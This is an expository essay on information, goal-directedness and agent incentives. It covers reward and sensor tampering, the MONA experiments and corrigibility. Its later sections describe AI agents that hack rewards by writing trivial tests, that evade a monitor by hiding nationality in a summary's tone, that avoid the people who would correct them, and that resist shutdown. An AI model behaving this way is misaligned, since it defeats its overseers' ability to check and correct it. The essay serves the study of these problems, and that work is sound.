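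Good results can therefore prove that a policy uses information, but a policy can use information and still do badly. Suppose a player sees all five bits of the computer's string and submits the opposite of each. Her answer has 5 bits of mutual information with the string but never matches it, so she does slightly worse than if she had guessed blind.

Entropy reduction is also an imperfect measure of whether a goal is reached, because a tank that always ends up low is as predictable as one that always ends up high. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to more general, convex cost functions. Just replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't work, because a blind controller allowed to start anywhere would start where its action works best, and no other controller could beat it. The square-root bound from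 the previous section avoids this problem by comparing policies from the same starting point.

### How much one bit can unlock

In the guessing game, the player's fifth bit removes 2.83 bits of entropy, so one bit of information can provide more than one bit of control. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, conjectured that observing N more bits would allow an agent at most N more "bits of optimization".

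Wentworth defines these by giving the agent a randomly chosen goal and asking how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome alone. The more freely the agent can steer the outcome, the more it reveals about the goal. The maximum the onlooker could learn is a channel capacity, with the agent as the sender.

The conjecture is false. Suppose the agent can freely set a million bits of the outcome, but only if it also enters the correct random 50-bit password; otherwise the outcome is all zeros. If the agent has to guess the password, it succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so its capacity is about a billionth of a bit. Seeing the password raises its capacity to a million bits. Each bit of the password that the agent observes doubles its chance of guessing the rest, and so roughly doubles its capacity.

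This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd, because capacity measures how many outcomes an agent can choose among, while entropy reduction measures how predictable it makes the outcome. The two measures also have different baselines, as in the example of a simpler lock. Its code is a single bit, set by a coin toss, and entering the right code erases a memory of 1,000 random bits.

| Controller | Entropy reduction (bits) |
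|---|---|
| Blind, code set by coin toss | 500 |
| Knows the code | 1,000 |
| Blind, code always 1 | 1,000 |

A controller that knows one bit removes 500 more bits of entropy than a blind controller with the same starting distribution. The theorem instead compares the informed controller with the last row, because its blind controllers may start from any distribution, including one in which the code never varies. The informed controller gains nothing by that comparison, so it is well within the limit.

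A system can therefore have a great deal of control over its surroundings even if its actions share only a few bits of mutual information with them.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The results so far concern tasks that someone has already specified. To ask whether a system has a goal of its own, we need to say what would count as having one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use this idea to define *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how much better than chance we can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given utility function.

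The assumption has to allow for agents that pursue a goal badly. For each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that reaches it. This gives a range of models, from an agent that acts at random to one that never makes a mistake. For a single decision, a model m chooses action a after observation o with probability

m(a|o) = exp(β E[U | a, o]) / Σₐ′ exp(β E[U | a′, o])

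where β controls how reliably the model picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches an optimal policy. The score uses the model that best predicts the real policy:

MEG = max E[ log m(a|o) − log(1/|A|) ]

Here |A| is the number of available actions, and the average is over what the real policy sees and does.

Suppose a mouse sees a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best model also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, which requires β = log 2 ≈ 0.69. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a model that chooses left or right with equal probability. The mouse's MEG is therefore 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69 nats, the maximum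 with two actions.

The first mouse's score equals the mutual information between the cheese's position and its movement, but only because of the set-up. For a single decision, the definition of MEG can be rearranged as

MEG = I(O;A) + [ log|A| − H(A) ] − misfit

The term in square brackets is positive when the policy uses some actions more than others. The misfit is the relative entropy between the real policy and the best model, averaged over the observations. Both are zero for a mouse that goes left and right equally often and whose action probabilities exactly match the model's predictions.

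| Policy | Mutual information | Uneven use of actions | Misfit | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Cheese is always on the left and the mouse always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Mouse goes left or right according to an irrelevant light | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Pump controller stops the pump when the alarm is lit | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.69 |

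(All figures are in nats and rounded.)

The mouse that always goes left gets the highest possible score without responding to anything. The mouse that follows the light responds as strongly as any mouse could, but it finds the cheese only half the time, and assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict where it will go. The pump's alarm is close to the first case, because the controller behaves exactly as we would predict from the costs of floods and stoppages even though the mutual information is low.

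Unlike mutual information, MEG is zero if the agent's actions can't affect the utility, even if the two are closely correlated. It also doesn't change if we multiply the utility function by a constant, whereas the result of an earlier method for inferring goals can. For the mouse that always finds the cheese, doubling the utilities in that method's formula would change the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, although the mouse and its goal are the same.

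Like dependence on observations, MEG is the same for a controller that reverses every gauge reading as for one that follows the gauge, because a model with a negative β predicts the reversing controller perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since a policy that always fails is as unlikely to be an accident as one that always succeeds. To tell the two apart, they suggest making MEG negative for policies that do worse than chance.

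### Testing the measure in a grid world

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent must cross from one top corner to the other. A cliff runs along the top row, and a wind blows the agent one square towards it 30% of the time. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

One experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four, and calculated the score of an optimal policy each time. A neural network also searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, in case the agent appeared to be pursuing something else.

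| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly fell as the goal grew, because more policies do well on an easier task, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal. For the larger goals, the search found a higher score than the true reward's. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its route better. In the first row, the search scored below the true reward, which a complete search could never do. The network may miss the best utility function, so its result is only a lower limit.

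Another experiment replaced a share of the agent's best moves with random ones. With 10% random moves, MEG for the true reward was only 2.4, though the search found a utility function that scored 26.1. At 50%, the figures were 0.20 and 2.9. The gap probably arises because the models predict that serious mistakes, such as stepping onto the cliff, will be much rarer than minor ones, while the test policies made both equally often. An agent that usually makes the best move can therefore score low for a given utility function because its mistakes differ from those the model predicts.

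The result also depends on which outcomes the analyst considers. If utility may depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the highest score, because we can always say that the agent wanted to do what it did. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, for this reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. But an analyst who leaves out the variable the agent cares about may find no sign of a goal.

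However, she doesn't always have to examine the distant effects of the controller's decisions. If the pump affects the pressure in the building's pipes only through the tank, a controller that seems directed at the pressure must seem at least as directed at the water level. MacDermott and colleagues prove that this holds for any set of variables that d-separates the agent's decisions from a more distant target.

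A harder problem is that MEG describes behaviour only in the circumstances where it is measured. The CoinRun agent would have looked strongly directed at the coin on its training levels, but moving the coin showed that it was just running right. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that comparing behaviour under interventions might separate real goals from spurious ones.

### Adapting when the world works differently

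In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use such interventions to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

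Their main example is another mouse, which chooses to go left or right on a patch of ice. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse does best to choose right, which gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If someone usually puts the cheese on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose, the mouse does better to choose left, and an agent that knew of the change would switch.

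This mouse observes nothing before it chooses, and in any one set-up it always goes the same way. Its actions therefore have no mutual information with any observation. But its *rule* for choosing changes when the mechanisms that connect the choice to the cheese change.

An ordinary thermostat is the opposite case. It responds to every change in temperature, but if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues likewise usually count a reinforcement learning system as an agent while it trains but not after its policy is frozen.

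The pump controller is like the thermostat. If an electrician crosses the wires, so that the command for the low setting produces the high one, the controller keeps applying the same rule to its gauge readings. Its average score falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while its interventional dependence on the gauge stays at 1. A controller that kept learning from its scores would soon reverse its rule.

To find agents by experiment, Kenton and colleagues treat each mechanism as a variable that the experimenter can change. She changes one mechanism at a time, lets the system adjust, and records which other mechanisms change in response. Two further checks establish what the adjustment is for:

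- If the decision no longer affects anything, a real decision rule stops adjusting. The mouse would have no reason to care about the cheese if it couldn't move.
- If a variable no longer affects anything further on, the rule keeps responding to changes in it only if the agent values it for its own sake. The mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if its position had nothing to do with getting cheese, so it values its position only as a means.

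Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct influence diagram, including which variables are decisions and which are utilities. They assume that every agent responds optimally to every change and breaks ties consistently, and that the experimenter can impose any deterministic mechanism. These conditions are hard to meet outside simulations and thought experiments.

MacDermott and colleagues, whose paper builds on this work, object that the definition doesn't settle what counts as a mechanism. Suppose an electrician randomly crosses or uncrosses the pump's wires every night, and a lamp shows whether they are crossed. A controller with the fixed rule "reverse the gauge when the lamp is on" always sends the right command. The controller adapts if we treat the wiring as part of the mechanism, but if we treat the wiring as an ordinary variable, it only responds to an observation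 and its rule never changes. Kenton and colleagues suggest counting a change as a change in mechanism only if it lasts over many rounds, giving the system time to learn about it. This makes the distinction workable, but whether a system counts as adapting then depends on how long we let it adjust and how much of its history we include.

### Recovering a model of the world from an agent's choices

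An agent that doesn't adapt may still have a policy that reflects how its surroundings work, because it was trained or designed in them. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have such a policy. The term "world model" is still ambiguous, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), but Richens and colleagues use it to mean estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

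They consider an agent that receives a goal, sees the full state of its surroundings, and has at least a certain success rate compared with the best possible agent. The proof reads the probabilities off the agent's choices between bets. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often a certain pump setting fills a certain tank, and the true answer is 90%. She gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

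- start by pressing the red button, then try the setting 50 times and fill the tank at most k times
- start by pressing the blue button, then try the setting 50 times and fill the tank more than k times

A competent agent presses the button for the bet it is more likely to win. If k is 20, it presses blue, because it can expect to fill the tank about 45 times. The experimenter raises k until the agent switches to red, which happens at around 45. She then knows that the probability is about 45/50, or 0.9, without running the pump or looking inside the agent.

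In general, the error in an estimated probability p is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible, as a fraction. Fifty attempts take 101 steps, since each attempt takes two and the button takes one. With δ = 0.1, the error is then at most 0.045. With goals of only 11 steps it could be as much as 0.14. An agent therefore needs a more accurate model to reach longer goals, though it can remain ignorant of very rare events.

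The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach in a single step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy contains no information about these probabilities. For example, the pump controller's choices indicate that following the gauge works better than reversing it, but they would be the same whether the gauge was right 60% or 99% of the time.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem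 to agents that see only part of the state. It also extends it to agents that randomise their choices, if they achieve more than half the best possible success rate. An agent this capable must therefore have a world model even if it randomises.

The older *good regulator theorem* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is often cited for the claim that every good controller must be a model of what it controls. Richens and colleagues object that it establishes only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's policy is deterministic, so a policy that always takes the same action would qualify. Their own theorem requires much more of a policy. It shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent consults it when planning or has any goals of its own, since the experimenter supplies all the goals.

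### Is dependence necessary for having a goal?

Goal-directedness doesn't require an agent's decisions to depend on current observations. The mouse on the ice sees nothing before it moves, yet by Kenton and colleagues' definition it is an agent that wants cheese. It must have learned where the cheese usually is, so its policy depends on earlier observations. For a device that can't learn, the relevant observations may have been its designer's. If agency requires some plasticity, as Abel and colleagues suggest, that plasticity may belong to the process that produced the agent, and a log of the finished agent's behaviour would not show it.

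An agent's decisions must depend on its observations if it is to do better than any fixed plan could. If the cheese moves from day to day, no mouse can find it more than half the time without information about where it is. So if a system keeps succeeding as conditions change, that is evidence that it observes those conditions or something related to them.

Dependence on observations is also not sufficient for goal-directedness. The decisions of the mouse that follows an irrelevant light depend completely on its observations, but nothing about its behaviour suggests that it wants the cheese. It might be pursuing another goal, such as ending up on the side the light indicates, and its MEG for that goal would be 0.69 nats. An analyst can nearly always invent such a goal after seeing the behaviour, so a high score is more convincing if she chose the goal beforehand.

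How an agent adapts to a change is better evidence of its goal than how much its decisions depend on its observations. Suppose an engineer finds a controller that does the opposite of what its gauge indicates. It may have a wiring fault, or someone may have built it to sabotage the building. Its log, interventional dependence and MEG are the same in both cases, so she can't use them to tell which explanation is right. She can instead cross the output wires and give the controller time to adjust. A faulty controller will now choose the right setting nearly every morning, because the two reversals cancel out. If the controller changes its rule and goes back to choosing the wrong setting, a wiring fault no longer explains its behaviour, and she has good reason to think the wrong setting is its goal.

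## Incentives to seek information and to tamper with it

An agent that pursues a goal may change its instruments as well as the world they measure. If a controller would score better with a working gauge, it gains by repairing a broken one. If its score is calculated from the gauge's reading, it may gain by making the gauge read wrong.

### When an observation is worth acting for

An agent has a reason to seek an observation if the value of the information exceeds the score the agent loses by obtaining it. Suppose the pump's gauge stays off until the controller switches it on, and switching it on lowers the score. The gauge is worth 0.4, so an ideal controller will switch it on if doing so lowers the score by less than 0.4.

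An agent may also have an incentive to keep an instrument working. In the building where running the pump with a burst pipe costs 50,000, suppose the alarm is dead on a fraction f of days. A dead alarm looks the same as a working alarm on a normal day. If the controller runs the pump whenever the alarm is dark, it loses an average of 0.01 × f × 50,000 = 500f a day. If it always leaves the pump off, it loses 0.99 a day. A daily test that finds and repairs every dead alarm is worth the smaller of these two losses. If the alarm is dead one day in 1,000, the test is worth 0.50 a day. If it is dead more than about one day in 500, an untested alarm is worth nothing, and the test restores its full value of 0.99 a day.

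An agent may also find a way to observe something that its designers assumed was hidden. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues gave the examples of a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards and a company that orders an extra market analysis. If a hidden variable has a positive value of information, designers may therefore need to protect it.

### Why the definition of an incentive changed

In the same 2019 paper, an agent has an *observation incentive* for any variable with a positive value of information. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected that this definition includes things an agent can't achieve. A pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair would have an observation incentive for her altitude, because knowing it would be valuable. But she has no way to find it out, so it can't influence what she does.

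The paper, co-written by Everitt, replaced observation incentives with response incentives, which require a causal path from the variable to the decision. It left the name and meaning of "value of information" unchanged.

The new definition doesn't cover the search for information unless the diagram includes a decision to search. Suppose the pilot's sensors can be repaired, and she first decides whether to repair them and then chooses an altitude. The diagram now contains the path

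repair → sensor → reading → choice of altitude → safety

so she can improve her safety by way of the sensor. If the sensors are beyond repair, the first arrow is missing and she has no such reason to act.

### Value of control

A variable has positive *value of control* if the agent could raise its best expected utility by choosing the variable's mechanism as well as its own policy:

max over π and g of E[U, with X following g] > max over π of E[U]

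Here π is the policy and g is the new mechanism for the variable X. The new mechanism can depend only on X's existing direct causes and its own background randomness.

If the pump controller could choose the tank's mechanism, it could keep the water level low every day and score 1 instead of 0.9. If it could choose the gauge's mechanism, it could make the gauge always correct and also score 1. The value of control is therefore 0.1 for both the tank and the gauge. It is zero for the display, because the display is nonrequisite.

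Everitt and colleagues prove in *Agent Incentives* that a diagram allows positive value of control for a variable if and only if the diagram's reduced graph, which leaves out nonrequisite information links, has a directed path from that variable to a utility node.

If a causal path from a variable to the agent's utility avoids the agent's decision, the agent may gain from controlling the variable directly. If the path passes through the decision, the agent may gain from having better information. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues illustrates this with a system that uses a step counter to recommend how many calories a user should eat. Getting the user to exercise more would improve her fitness directly, while updating the counter's firmware would improve the recommendation.

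An agent can benefit from observing a variable even if it would gain nothing by controlling it. For example, dirty gym clothes are evidence that someone has exercised, but getting the clothes dirty without exercising would not make that person fitter.

### Instrumental control incentives

Value of control has the same limitation as observation incentives, because it includes variables that the agent can't influence. Carey and colleagues' example is a chess program, which would always benefit from controlling its opponent's decision to resign, even if it had no way to cause a resignation. An *instrumental control incentive* also requires that the agent's decision can affect the variable. An analyst can test for one on a variable X as follows.

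1. Take an optimal policy and a situation in which the agent has to decide.
2. Work out what value X would have taken if the agent had made some other decision d.
3. Give X that value, but let the agent's actual decision determine everything else that doesn't depend on X.
4. Check whether the agent's expected utility has changed.

A variable X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision in some situation would change expected utility through its effect on X alone. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe this as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. X has the incentive if changing the first copy changes expected utility.

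A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path from the decision to a utility node passes through X or ends at it. In the original pump example, the setting affects the score but not the morning water level, so the water level has value of control but no instrumental control incentive.

The definition leaves out side effects. If the pump's noise wakes the tenants but doesn't affect the score, the controller has no incentive to control the noise. The controller will still wake them if the highest-scoring setting is loud.

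### Recommending posts for clicks

Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to a system that chooses which posts to show a user. Its designers want it to suit her interests, but not to change her opinions so that she clicks more. If the reward is the number of clicks, the diagram includes the path

posts → user's later opinions → clicks

and so allows an instrumental control incentive on her opinions. They propose rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks instead, using a separately trained model of her preferences. Her later opinions don't affect the prediction, so the path disappears. The system still has an incentive to choose posts with many predicted clicks, so it still has a reason to show her things she likes.

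The remedy works only if the model predicts what the user would click if earlier posts had not changed her opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered by itself.

A numerical example shows why the condition matters. Suppose the system shows a user two posts. She clicks on a calm post with probability 0.5. She clicks on an angry post with probability 0.3, or 0.9 if she has just seen another angry post.

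| Posts shown | Real clicks | Prediction from posts offered singly | Prediction from a log of angry pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two calm | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One of each | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Two angry | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

A system rewarded for real clicks shows the user two angry posts, because the first makes the user more likely to click on the second. When the reward comes instead from a model trained on posts offered singly, the system shows two calm posts and gets 0.2 fewer real clicks. The last column uses a model whose data on angry posts came from users who saw them in pairs. Half of those posts followed another angry post, so the model predicts the average click rate, 0.6, for every angry post. The system then shows angry posts again, although its reward doesn't depend on this user's later opinions.

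Even with a suitable model, the posts may change a user's opinions as a side effect. A user who liked angry posts from the start would get more of them.

A similar problem arises when a system is rewarded for correctly predicting the future. If investors trust it, its prediction that a company will go bankrupt may cause the bankruptcy. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong proposed tossing a coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets no reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system is rewarded if the answer turns out to be correct. The system therefore can't earn reward by using its answers to change events, but people can't use the answers that earn reward.

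### One sensor, two uses

In the original pump example, an accurate gauge can only help the controller, because the score depends on the tank and not on the reading. This changes if the reward is based on a sensor.

Another pump has a sensor that is always right unless someone jams it. Each morning the tank's level is equally likely to be too low or too high, and each case needs a different setting. The right setting brings the tank to its target level by evening on 90% of days, while the wrong one never does and also wears out the pump. The controller's reward is 1 if the tank is on target in the evening and 0 otherwise, minus 0.3 if it used the wrong setting. The controller could also permanently jam the sensor so that it always reads "on target".

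| What uses the sensor | Expected reward if it works | Expected reward if jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the controller's decision | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Only the reward calculation | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.85 |

In the first row, jamming forces the controller to guess which setting to use, while an undamaged meter still checks the result. In the second, jamming the reward sensor makes every day look like a success, and the controller still has another sensor to guide its decision. In the last row, jamming also gives a perfect evening reading, but the controller chooses the wrong setting half the time and is penalized for the wear.

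Sharing a sensor therefore discourages tampering here, but only because the penalty for wear is large and the jam is permanent. The controller would gain by jamming the shared sensor if the penalty were less than 0.2, or if it could jam the sensor after each morning's reading and clear it overnight.

### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

In reinforcement learning, a *reward function* is a program that converts information about the state of the world into the number that the agent maximises. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with this program from tampering with its inputs. They compare three causal paths:

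- The intended path: action → state of the world → reward
- Tampering with the reward function: action → reward function → reward
- Tampering with its inputs: action → sensor → reading → reward

In a 1950s experiment that resembles tampering with the reward function, researchers put electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats pressed a button to stimulate themselves until they forgot to eat and sleep. In a hypothetical example of input tampering, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving.

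The paper illustrates both incentives with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds, but the reward function at first rewards rocks instead. A user corrects the reward function if the agent visits the user's square. The agent can also change which objects are rewarded by stepping on two other squares. An ordinary agent that plans well makes the reward function reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. In another version, the reward depends on how many diamonds the agent's camera shows in the goal area. The agent gets the most reward by covering its view with fake diamonds.

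### Removing the paths

One remedy for tampering with the reward function is to judge future outcomes by the *current* reward function. A later change to the program then can't make today's plans look better, which removes the path from action through later reward function to reward. But another path may remain:

action → later reward function → later action → state → reward

If the agent expects a change to its reward function to alter its later actions, it gains by keeping the current one. On the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues remove this path too by having the agent plan as if it will follow its current reward function permanently. It then gains nothing by avoiding the user or changing the rewards, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

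This result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the program, the agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate.

A second approach bases the reward on what the user wants and treats the user's feedback only as evidence of that. Feedback no longer affects the reward directly, so the agent gains nothing from feedback that is merely favourable. It still gains from informative feedback, just as the pump controller gains from an accurate gauge. This incentive is usually desirable, though Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcibly interrogate the user. The designers must also specify how feedback relates to what the user wants, because the agent never observes the user's wishes directly and so can't learn the relation from data.

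The agent could instead use the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. Its real actions can't alter that hypothetical choice. This approach doesn't require specifying how feedback relates to the user's wishes, but the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the hypothetical case.

One remedy for input tampering is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest sensor reading. This removes the direct arrow from reading to reward. Readings still affect beliefs, but an agent that has stuck fake diamonds on its camera has no reason to believe they are real. The agent must also evaluate its plans using its current way of forming beliefs, or it might gain by corrupting how it forms them. The remedy requires a reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly,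 which may be hard to build.

Another remedy leaves the path in place but removes the benefit of using it. If the reward function depends on the whole history of actions and readings, it can give no further reward once the agent tampers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a suitable reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, but their proof uses one that gives reward only for following that exact policy, and a designer who knew the policy could program it directly.

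None of these remedies ensures that the designers have specified the right task. If the reward function rewards the wrong outcome, an agent can get undeserved reward even without tampering.

### Testing a remedy

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a method that removes paths through later steps. They were concerned with *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward for behaviour its designers would reject. Some reward hacks take several steps, such as weakening a test and then passing it.

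Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for all the rewards that follow. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", gives it credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later:

choose a to maximise immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where s is the current situation. The overseer must judge from foresight, without seeing how things turn out. In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, each action has a directed path through every later state to every later reward. Under MONA, later states and rewards have no effect on what the action earns, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on them. It does have one on the current approval, so it may still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step.

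In the first experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model judged whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The agent therefore built the sensor for its own reward. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it used a list already in order and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten training runs per method, MONA agents earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

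In the second experiment, the agent summarised each loan application, then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

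MONA agents scored about 0.4. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher and almost never triggered the monitor, because they hid the nationality in the tone of the summary. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed this by changing only the nationality on each application, which sharply lowered the ordinary agents' scores but hardly affected those of the MONA agents.

The third experiment, *Camera Dropbox*, used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, where a camera detects it and ends the task. But the agent can get more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated success rates from the original experiment's published data and also tried replacing the ideal approval with approval from a model trained on examples.

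| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. He trained the agent in that row for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and it usually failed at the task.

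### What approval costs, and when it fails

MONA can lose performance even when the approval is good, because the agent won't learn a plan whose benefits the overseer can't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players at first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can still do better than imitating an expert. If the approval equals the future reward the expert would expect after each action, the MONA policy gets at least as much reward as the expert. In 2025 they nevertheless advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could monitor and correct.

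An intermediate method between MONA and ordinary training gives each action credit for rewards up to a fixed number of steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, increasing this number helped the agent complete the task when the approval was noisy, but also made reward hacking more likely.

The overseer must also avoid basing approval on results. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and approval depended on whether that decision was correct. This restored the path from summary through decision to reward. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, and the fixed copy responded to that tone.

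A diagram can miss a path like this if it leaves out how other parts of the system adapt. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe an agent that earns only the score a critic assigns to each action. The diagram has no path from the action through later events to that score. But if the critic learns to predict reward from those events, the agent will act as if it were seeking the reward itself.

### Does a trained system follow the diagram?

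A diagram describes what a policy would do if it were optimal for the objective drawn in it, but training may produce a policy that isn't optimal for that objective. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run right, which a diagram of its reward wouldn't have predicted. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that a system trained to look only one step ahead might still learn to optimise over longer periods. They accept that a model could pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged.

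In one run of their own loan experiment, the agent's behaviour didn't follow the reward. They had accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the agent would have earned *more* by mentioning nationality, but it still hid nationality in the tone of the summary instead. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, and that this tendency shaped what it learned.

The reply is that a diagram shows what training will reinforce if the agent tries it. When tampering increases reward, better training makes the agent more likely to discover it and keep doing it. If the diagram has no path from tampering to reward, training doesn't support tampering, so any tendency to tamper must have another source. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training in Camera Dropbox with an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the habit and learned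 the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch. The contrastive-belief experiment on o3 also fits the reply, since the grader's preferences had more influence on the model later in training.

This reply is good for situations that come up during training, but weaker for opportunities that first appear afterwards, because training has neither rewarded nor discouraged the agent's response to them. If during training an agent never encountered a camera it could block, we can't conclude from the diagram that it will leave one alone. An engineer would have to test the agent with such a camera in a safe setting.

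## Corrigibility as a pattern of dependence

If the engineer finds that the agent does block the camera, she will want to switch it off or retrain it. The agent may have a reason to prevent this, because it can usually achieve more of its goal by continuing to run with that goal intact. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent *corrigible* if it accepts correction despite such reasons. They require at least four things of it:

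- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Applied to shutdown, the core of this list is two requirements about dependence. The agent's action should depend on the human's request, so that it stops when asked. Its earlier actions should not improperly influence that request, for example by deceiving the person who would make it.

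The second demand can't rule out all influence. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that an agent that manipulates its user to avoid shutdown is resisting shutdown, while one that avoids it by satisfying the user is not.

Soares and colleagues argue against trying to meet the second demand by penalising the agent for deception or for blocking its shutdown button. The agent would still want to avoid correction, and would search for methods that the penalties don't cover. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would prefer an agent that has no reason to resist correction.

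### The off switch as a source of information

An agent might accept shutdown because it learns something from the request. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only she knows what the action is worth to her, compared with 0 for switching off.

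Suppose the action is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0, the same as switching off. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is worth +1 and switches the robot off when it is worth −1. The expected utility is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so waiting gains 0.5. In general, if U is the action's value to the human,

gain from waiting = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

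This is a value-of-information calculation, with the human's decision as the observation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same comparison to explain why a robot never does worse by waiting for a fully rational human to decide.

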